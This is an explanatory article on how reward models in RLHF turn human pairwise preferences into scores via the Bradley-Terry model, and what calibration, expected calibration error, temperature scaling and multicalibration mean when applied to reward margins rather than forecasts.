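# Calibrating Reward Models to Human Preferences: What Debiasing by Source Model or Response Type Can and Cannot Correct

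## How human comparisons become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judges, who could not read every answer that training produces. The language model whose answers are scored is called the policy model. It learns to write whatever scores well, so errors in the scores become errors in its behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calibrate reward models, that is, to bring their scores closer to what people prefer. Some proposed corrections simply add or subtract a constant for every answer that comes from a particular language model, or for every answer of a certain length or format. The effect of a constant depends on what kind of number the score is, which depends on how the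 reward model learned to produce it.

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. After a language model's initial training, developers now combine RLHF with fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where the result can be checked directly. Reward models matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

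### From a choice to a label

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it in cold water. Answer B is longer and better written, but it recommends hot water, which may set the stain. A person reads both and picks A.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected choices of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, saw two possible answers at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each remaining record contained only a prompt, a winner and a loser, whether the preference was clear or overwhelming.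 The records are also noisy, and when Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists the usual sources of the label as human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

### From labels to scores

To get from winners and losers to numbers, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer A to B as

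P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising a loss of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) for each comparison. A few values show how this behaves:

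| Margin r_A − r_B | Probability that people prefer A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Suppose the reward model initially scores the well-written answer B 1 point higher than A, but the person chooses A. The loss is then 1.31, and the update raises A's score relative to B's. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin between the two scores equals one minus the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. It is 0.73 here, and would have been 0.27 if the model had already scored A 1 point higher than B.

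The scoring network is usually a language model itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common construction, which starts with the policy model before reinforcement learning and adds one layer on top that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and the answer, and its output at the last token (the last unit of text) is the score.

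The loss depends only on the margin between the scores of A and B. Adding 5 to both scores does not change the loss, nor does adding any amount that depends only on the prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and some developers shift the scores so that they average zero. Corrections by source model or format work by changing the margin, as adding 5 to A's score alone would.

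The logistic curve is an assumption about how people disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of conditions under which it holds. Every answer has a fixed value for its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal leaning to each answer and picks the one with the higher total, so the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn. The differences between these leanings follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for every prompt. A normal distribution would give Thurstone's older model instead, and the choice between the two is mostly a matter of fit and mathematical convenience. The equal spread seems more doubtful, because it implies that a margin of 1 represents the same level of agreement for a prompt about a wine stain as for one about a love poem.

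If a hundred people compared A with B and 73 of them chose A, the total loss would be lowest at a margin of almost exactly 1. But nobody collects a hundred votes on each pair. In the typical data set that Sun and colleagues describe, each answer appears in just one comparison. With a single vote for A, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. The margin stays limited because the same network has to fit thousands of other comparisons and because developers stop training early, traditionally after one pass through the data. (A second pass sometimes helps. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave two passes to eight of the eighteen best reward models they trained.) The margin for the wine stain therefore depends on what the network has learned from other prompts. Whether it matches the share of people who would choose A is the question of calibration, and it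 has to be tested empirically.

### What developers do with the score

The least demanding use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16. Malik and colleagues also had one policy model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, then used 113 reward models to choose among them. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy model, but it requires generating N answers for each one shown. The highest-scoring answer is chosen whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

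Reinforcement learning changes the policy model itself. Left alone with the scores, the policy model would drift towards any text that happens to score well, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. The standard objective therefore contains a penalty:

maximise (average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The term KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of the policy model π have moved from those of the starting model π₀. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the answers varied, since without it the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. The objective has an exact optimum:

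π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When β is very large, the rewards have little effect and the policy stays close to the starting model. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer.

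Suppose the starting model gives answer B twice as often as answer A, and the reward model favours A by a margin of 1. With β = 1, the optimal model gives A about 1.4 times as often as B. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 3.7, and with β = 0.1 it is about 11,000. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main experiments, which would put the ratio above 200 million. Real training does not get that far. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible, so developers approach the optimum step by step with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and keep an intermediate version. The formula still shows that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and that adding a constant to the scores of one group of answers multiplies that group's odds against all the others by a factor that grows exponentially with the constant.

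Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same optimum without a reinforcement learning stage. They turned the formula around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy model:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term, which contains the sum that nobody could compute, cancels when the reward for one answer is subtracted from the reward for another answer to the same prompt. The remaining difference can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy model currently ranks in the wrong order.

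In its original form, DPO needs no separate reward model because the preferences come from people. Reward models have since been used to label the preferences instead. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models that favour particular policy models, used a reward model to score pairs of answers, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained a policy model on these labels by DPO. Only the sign of the margin between the two scores determines which answer is labelled as preferred. If the reward model scores the hot-water answer even slightly above the cold-water one, the policy model learns to recommend hot water.

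### Elo scores

People also compare whole language models with one another. The usual summary is an Elo score, a rating system that began in chess. For a model O against a reference model R, the expected win rate of O is

1/(1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

A tie counts as half a win. If model O is rated 70 points below model R, the exponent is 70/400 = 0.175, and 10 to that power is about 1.50. O's expected win rate against R is therefore 1/(1 + 1.50), or 40%, even though a 70-point gap may look large on a leaderboard.

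The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. Rewriting its power of 10 as a power of e converts a gap of d Elo points into a margin of d/173.7, because 400/ln(10) ≈ 173.7. One unit of margin is therefore about 174 Elo points, the conversion factor that Bai and colleagues give, and corresponds to a win rate of 73%. The deficit of 70 points is a margin of −0.40.

Comparing whole models' reward scores with their Elo scores has to involve averaging win probabilities over prompts, as Zhu and colleagues do, rather than averaging margins. Suppose one policy model beats another by a margin of 4 on one prompt and loses by 2 on the next. The average margin is 1, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%, or about 174 Elo points. But the two win probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, and their average is 0.55, or about 35 Elo points. The results differ because the logistic curve flattens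 at both ends, so a large win on one prompt does little to make up for a loss on another.

### Arenas and benchmarks

The best-known source of such ratings is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The site later became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. Many papers call its scores Elo scores, but they are Bradley-Terry ratings, which Arena's *FAQ* describes as similar to Elo. The site computes them from all votes together, excluding those from voters who knew which models were answering.

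By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes, and it now publishes separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and other categories. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an agent leaderboard, opened in June, that uses signals such as retries and users' disapproval in addition to votes. The same log shows that human votes, the standard for judging reward models, also have biases that must be estimated and removed. In one new kind of comparison, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term for each of these biases to its Bradley-Terry fit.

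AlpacaEval uses a language model instead of human voters to judge answers to 805 fixed questions. It reports win rates, including a version that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Zhu and colleagues cite a 98% rank correlation between its results and those of Chatbot Arena.

RewardBench and RM-Bench test the reward models themselves. The original RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores a good answer above a bad answer to the same prompt. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety at three levels of difficulty, and tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and distinguish substance from style.

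Scores on these tests predict performance better for some uses than for others. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and its performance in best-of-N sampling. The relationship was much weaker in their 17 reinforcement learning runs. All reasonably good reward models led to policy models of similar quality, but some top-scoring ones did badly because they were trained from a different base model than the policy model.

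Most of these tests also measure only which answer scores higher, not by how much. An exception is a small part of RewardBench 2 that uses questions with several equally right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" can lose that credit even if it never ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

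## What calibration means for a probabilistic classifier

The logistic function turns a reward margin of 1 into a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. We can check that probability by collecting many comparisons that were each given a 73% chance and counting how often people preferred the first answer. Weather forecasters have checked their forecasts this way for more than a century. Machine learning researchers apply the same test to classifiers, which are models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes, such as rain and no rain.

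A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Of all the days with a 70% forecast of rain, 70% should be rainy. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p that the forecaster uses,

where X is whatever the forecaster knows about the day, f(X) is the forecast, and Y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. On the 15 occasions with a forecast between 40% and 49%, it rained 8 times, or 53%, so these forecasts were a little low. A reliability diagram plots such comparisons, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the event happened less often than forecast.

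### Calibrated but useless

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of ten winter days in each of two cities. It rains on 8 of the days in city A and 2 of the days in city B. One forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for every day in A and 20% for every day in B. A second always predicts 50%, the overall frequency of rain, or base rate, since it rains on 10 of the 20 days. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each prediction matches how often it rains on the days that receive it. But the second forecaster doesn't help anyone decide which city to visit.

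The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and it is 0.16 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the score is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. Both forecasters have a calibration loss of zero, so their scores differ only in refinement loss. Relabelling the forecasts can remove calibration loss, but reducing refinement loss requires a better way of telling rainy days from dry ones.

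Good accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but far too confident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. A reward model can do the same by widening the margin on a single vote. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, so a model's age or accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration.

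### How much has to match

Calibration can mean several things when there are more than two outcomes. Each outcome, such as sun, rain or snow, is an output class, which is different from a group of answers that share a source or format.

The least demanding requirement is that forecasts are correct on average, meaning that the average forecast probability of rain equals the base rate. A forecaster who gave 0% every day in rainy city A and 100% every day in dry city B would still meet it if the average forecast and the overall base rate were both 50%.

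Class-wise calibration applies the definition above to each output class separately. On days when the forecast gives rain a probability of 0.3, it should rain 30% of the time, and the same must hold for every class and every probability. Full calibration, also called strong or multi-class calibration, applies the definition to the whole forecast. Of all days with the forecast (0.6 sun, 0.3 rain, 0.1 snow), 60% should be sunny, 30% rainy and 10% snowy.

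Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, show how the two can come apart. The forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) both give rain a probability of 0.3. If it rains on 20% of the days with the first forecast and 40% of the days with the second, and the two are equally common, the average is 30%. The rain forecasts pass the class-wise test although both are wrong. With only these two forecasts, sun or snow would still fail, since the probabilities on each day have to add up to one. Two more forecasts complete the example:

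| Forecast (sun, rain, snow) | What happens on those days |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 |

If the four forecasts are equally common, every class-wise condition holds. For example, the first and third rows both give sun a probability of 0.6, and sun occurs on 70% and 50% of those days, which averages to 60%. Yet none of the four forecasts matches the observed frequencies on the days it is given. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

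Many papers test a narrower property, confidence calibration, which concerns only the probability of the most likely class. This can miss important errors in the other probabilities. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, where a patient would want the 10% to be right too.

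### Expected calibration error

Most forecasts take many different values, and few cases share exactly the same one. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar values and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 predictions of one event:

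| Predictions in the bin | Number | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, is (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.19. About 60% of that comes from the seven predictions of 0.7 or 0.8, only two of which came true. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies the same formula to reward models' preference probabilities.

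The ECE depends heavily on how the predictions are binned. For the same predictions and outcomes, it drops to 0.09 if all 30 predictions go into a single bin and rises to 0.24 if each of the twelve distinct values gets its own bin.

Wide bins hide errors because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a bin contains a hundred predictions of 0.65, of which 75 come true, and a hundred predictions of 0.75, of which 65 come true. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the higher predictions belong to the less likely events. Kumar and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the binned error is never higher than the true error. In their experiment on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated classifier. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice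 that.

With limited data, narrow bins can instead overstate calibration error. Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 50% every time. If a bin holds four outcomes, the observed frequency will often be 25% or 75% by chance, and the expected gap between forecast and frequency is 0.19. With a hundred outcomes it is still 0.04. These gaps don't cancel across bins, because the formula takes absolute values. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the distortion is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of predictions give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. An ECE of 0.03 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the size of the test set. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 calibration metrics, many of them attempts to fix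 such problems.

The ECE also depends on which cases are in the test set. The forecaster who always gives 50% has an ECE of zero when both cities contribute the same number of test days. If three quarters of the test days come from city A, it rains on 65% of all test days and the ECE rises to 0.15. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated on one population and miscalibrated on another while giving the same forecasts.

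### Three repairs

The standard ways to correct miscalibration adjust the classifier's outputs without retraining it, using labelled examples held out from training. The most direct, histogram binning, replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. In the table above, all predictions of 0.7 and 0.8 would become 0.29.

Histogram binning discards any differences between predictions in the same bin, and it can change the order of predictions in different bins. Here, the 0.29 replaces higher predictions than the 0.43 does, since the 0.43 would replace predictions of 0.3 and 0.4. The classifier may have ranked these cases wrongly, but with seven examples in each bin, the reversal could easily be due to chance. Isotonic regression, a related method, prevents such reversals by requiring the new values never to fall as the original predictions rise. Histogram binning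 also needs many labels. Kumar and colleagues show that the number needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of bins.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number. It works on the log-odds of a prediction, ln(p/(1 − p)), the quantity that the logistic function turns back into a probability. Every log-odds value is divided by the same temperature T:

new prediction = σ(log-odds / T).

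A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Suppose that predictions of 0.9 come true only 0.75 of the time. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, or log-odds of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The temperature that corrects these predictions is ln 9 / ln 3 = 2.

The same temperature applies to all the other predictions, whether or not they need correcting. At T = 2, a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.55. If predictions of 0.6 had been coming true 60% of the time, they would now be underconfident. In practice, developers choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the labelled examples, so it is a compromise across all of them.

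For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling keeps all predictions in the same order and leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged. With several classes, it doesn't change which class is most likely in each case, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature alone was often enough. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while histogram binning cut it to 2.7%. These figures use 15 bins, so the remaining error may be larger than measured.

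A wrong base rate calls for a different repair. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which half the days were rainy, and then moves to a place with four rainy days for every dry one. If rainy days look the same in both places, and dry days do too, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of every rain forecast by 4. That is the same as adding the constant ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to every log-odds value. The effects of the two repairs are quite different:

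| Original prediction | After temperature 2 | After adding ln 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The constant moves every prediction in the same direction, including a prediction of 0.5. For a yes-or-no event, this keeps the order of the predictions but can change which outcome is predicted. A day with a prediction of 0.4 was classified as dry before the correction and is classified as rainy after it. With several classes, each class can have its own constant, so the most likely class may change.

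Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no events, fits a multiplier and a constant together. Guo and colleagues also tried fitting a separate multiplier and constant for each class. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this version and temperature scaling both had an ECE of 1.3%. The tie isn't surprising, since the training and test images came from the same source and the base rates were correct.

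A class constant can't correct errors that differ within the class. The forecaster who gives 50% for rain in both cities should raise the log-odds by 1.39 in city A and lower them by 1.39 in city B, but a constant for rain has to be the same in both. With equal numbers of days from each city, the best constant is zero, so the forecasts don't change.

### Calibration within subgroups

Calibration over a whole population therefore doesn't guarantee calibration within any particular part of it. For Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, this was a fairness problem. A bank could assign every applicant from a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average probability of repaying a loan. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole, but they would disadvantage applicants with good prospects by underestimating their chances of repaying.

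They proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration. It starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap, and asks for approximate calibration in each of them. For every group G and every prediction p,

|P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p and X is in G) − p| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. (The full definition makes an exception for sets with very few cases.) The requirement can't cover every conceivable group. One such group is the set of days on which it did rain in city A. The good forecaster gave 80% for those days and it rained on all of them, but nobody could have picked them out beforehand. The collection therefore contains only groups that an algorithm can identify from the available data.

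To achieve multicalibration, an algorithm finds a group and a predicted value where the gap is too large and shifts those predictions. It repeats the search because some towns are both coastal and northern, so a correction for coastal towns may miscalibrate the forecasts for northern ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the procedure need not make predictions less accurate, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

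Calibration is harder to measure in subgroups than in a whole population. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) computes the ECE separately in each subgroup and reports the highest. A small subgroup has few outcomes per bin, so its ECE can be high by chance, and the more subgroups there are, the more likely this is to happen in at least one of them.

Some evidence suggests that multicalibration is worth the extra work. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It trains decision trees on each case's features and current prediction to find miscalibrated regions, so nobody has to list the groups. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved the ECE for 86%. These models had plenty of data. *Augmented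 Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), however, cites benchmarks on which ordinary isotonic regression gave better calibration within groups than setting aside part of the data for a separate multicalibration step.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement, met when the average prediction in each group matches the average outcome. *Calibration for the Masses* treats this as the starting point, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) contrasts it with full multicalibration. If the groups don't overlap, adding a separate constant to the log-odds in each group is enough to achieve multiaccuracy. In the two cities, constants of +1.39 and −1.39 would turn the 50% forecasts into the correct 80% and 20%.

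But suppose that in a third city half the forecasts are 0.9 and come true 75% of the time, while the other half are 0.1 and come true 25% of the time. The average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50%, so the forecasts pass the weaker test. Raising them all would improve the low ones and make the high ones worse, and lowering them all would do the reverse. A temperature of 2 would correct both. Adding a constant to the scores of one policy model's answers has the same limit as raising or lowering all the forecasts.

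## What changes when the output is a reward score

Unlike a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, a single reward score doesn't refer to an event that anyone can check, since adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any prediction about which answer people prefer. The logistic function would turn a score of 3.2 into 0.96, but that number wouldn't be the probability of any event.

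The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. All answers about wine stains could score around 10 and all love poems around −10, and the loss would be no higher than if both groups averaged zero. A gap of 20 points between a laundry tip and a poem is therefore no evidence that people would like the tip more. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another, leaving a single free constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues recommend collecting such comparisons because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. But most preference data sets only compare answers to the same prompt.

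Only the differences between reward scores are informative. Bai and colleagues used such differences to test their reward models for gender bias. They scored sentences such as "The CEO was a lady" and measured how much the score changed when they replaced the last word with its male counterpart. They compared this with the change between two words for the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend". The differences within a gender were at least as large, so they saw no substantial bias.

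The free constant can also distort uncertainty estimates. A common method trains several reward models and uses the spread of their scores to estimate uncertainty. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them −7 and −8. The margin is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation of the scores for A is about 7. *RewardUQ*, which compares several such methods, describes a penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero to prevent this.

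### Preference calibration

What a reward model does predict is the outcome of a choice between two answers, and that prediction can be right or wrong in the forecaster's sense. Preference calibration means that, of all pairs for which the model gives the first answer a probability p of winning, people prefer the first answer in a fraction p:

P(A preferred to B | σ(r_A − r_B) = p) = p for every p.

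Each probability corresponds to one margin, so the test can equally well group pairs by margin. The comparison with a rain forecaster looks like this:

| | Rain forecaster | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | It rains | A person chooses answer A over answer B |
| Unit | One day | Two answers to the same prompt |
| Observable frequency | Share of rainy days among days with the same forecast | Share of choices for the first answer among pairs with the same margin |
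| Free constant | None: adding a constant to the log-odds changes the forecast | One for each prompt: adding it to all answers changes no prediction |

Each pair usually has only one vote, so researchers have to measure how often people agree with the model's ranking across many pairs with similar score margins. Suppose people choose the higher-scoring answer in 73 of 100 such pairs. This could happen because annotators disagree, and each pair would split 73 to 27 if a hundred people voted on it. It could also happen because everyone agrees about every pair, but the model ranks 27 of them in the wrong order.

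Another difference is that a pair has no natural first answer. "A beats B" and "B loses to A" are the same outcome, unlike rain and no rain. Data sets usually list the winner first, which can distort measured calibration. If a model gives one answer in each of 100 pairs a 70% chance of winning, and people choose that answer in 70 of them, the model is perfectly calibrated. But when the winner is always listed first, the data contain 70 predictions of 0.7 and 30 predictions of 0.3, and all 100 come true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped and the outcome reversed. That gives 100 predictions of 0.7, of which 70 come true, and 100 predictions of 0.3, of which 30 come true, so the ECE is zero.

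Entering each pair twice also fixes the base rate at 50%. A reward model that gives every answer the same score therefore has an ECE of zero on any test set, like the forecaster who always predicts the base rate. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that rate the steps of a solution, warns that such predictors can score well on ECE.

The symmetry between the two answers also limits the possible repairs. Dividing all margins by a temperature preserves it, but a nonzero constant in Platt scaling breaks it. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, fits σ(a × margin + b) on half of a set of pairs from RM-Bench and reports an ECE below 3% on the other half. If b were 0.5, a pair with a margin of zero would give A a 62% chance of beating B, and swapping the answers would give B a 62% chance of beating A. The result can therefore be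 read as a preference probability only if b is set to zero. An offset for one response class preserves the symmetry, because its contribution to the margin changes sign when the answers are swapped.

### Five meanings of one word

Papers about reward models use "calibration" for several other conditions as well. They differ in what has to match what:

| What has to match | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
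| Margins and choices | Among pairs with the same margin, people choose the first answer as often as the logistic function of that margin predicts. | At a margin of 1, people choose the first answer 73% of the time. |
| Scores and a rating scale | Each answer's score lies in the range reserved for the quality label that graders give it. | Answers that graders call good score between 7 and 9. |
| Scores with and without an irrelevant feature | Once the bias term is gone, the feature no longer affects the score of equally good answers. | Equally good answers of 100 and 300 words get the same score. |
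| Model averages and Elo scores | One language model's average win probability against another, computed from rewards, equals the win rate that their Elo scores imply. | A model rated 70 points below another wins 40% of the time by rewards too. |
| Stated confidence and quality | The reward is higher for high stated confidence if the answer is good, and for low stated confidence if it is bad. | A wrong answer scores higher with "Confidence: 2" than with "Confidence: 9". |

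A rating scale gives each score a meaning on its own, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) asks a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and takes the probability-weighted average of the digits as the reward. Extra training labels tie the digits 1 to 3 to bad answers, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 7 to 9 to good ones. A developer could then show only answers that score at least 7.

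On RewardBench, the ECE across these three levels was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on preferences alone and 5.2% with the extra labels. However, the same 32-billion-parameter model's ordinary RewardBench score, which depends only on ranking, fell from 91.3 to 88.9 with the extra labels. The researchers suspect that errors in the labels, which came mostly from an AI system, caused the drop.

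Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied why policy models state more confidence in their answers after RLHF. They appended a random confidence score to each answer in RewardBench, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, ranked 92% of the original pairs correctly, but only 41% when the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one high. When two copies of the same answer differed only in stated confidence, ArmoRM scored the confident copy higher 97% of the time for good answers and 87% for bad ones. A model trained by DPO had a weaker bias, favouring the confident copy about 60% of the time in both cases.

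One of the two remedies Leng and colleagues tried retrains the reward model on copies of answers with stated confidence added, so that confidence raises the score of good answers and lowers the score of bad ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of a policy model based on Llama3-8B by 6.4 points compared with standard PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. This ECE compares the policy model's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, so it doesn't measure the reward model's margins.

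The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 then earns 2.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 with a confidence of 0.1. But the running average covers many prompts, so the method depends on the overall level of each prompt's scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix. If all the scores for one prompt are 3 points too high, even bad answers to that prompt score above the average, and the policy model gets a higher reward for stating high confidence in them.

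A reward model can satisfy one of the five conditions and fail another. Suppose it scores the cold-water answer about the wine stain 8 and the hot-water answer 2, and graders call the first good and the second bad. The scores fit the rating scale, but the margin of 6 implies that 99.8% of people prefer the cold-water answer. If only 80% do, the margin should be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing both scores by 4.3 would produce that margin but lower the scores to about 1.9 and 0.5, so the good answer would count as bad on the rating scale.

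In *CHARM*, Zhu and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement with Elo scores, which can hide even larger errors. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 88% of practical questions and 12% of poems, while a reward model prefers X on 12% of practical questions and 88% of poems. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, people and the reward model each choose X half the time overall. Their averages match exactly, even though the reward model is badly wrong about both kinds of prompt.

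Preference calibration and honest confidence may conflict. If people prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, a reward model with perfectly calibrated margins will reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Removing that preference from the model would make its scores less accurate at predicting what people choose, though a developer might well accept that.

### How long the early curve held

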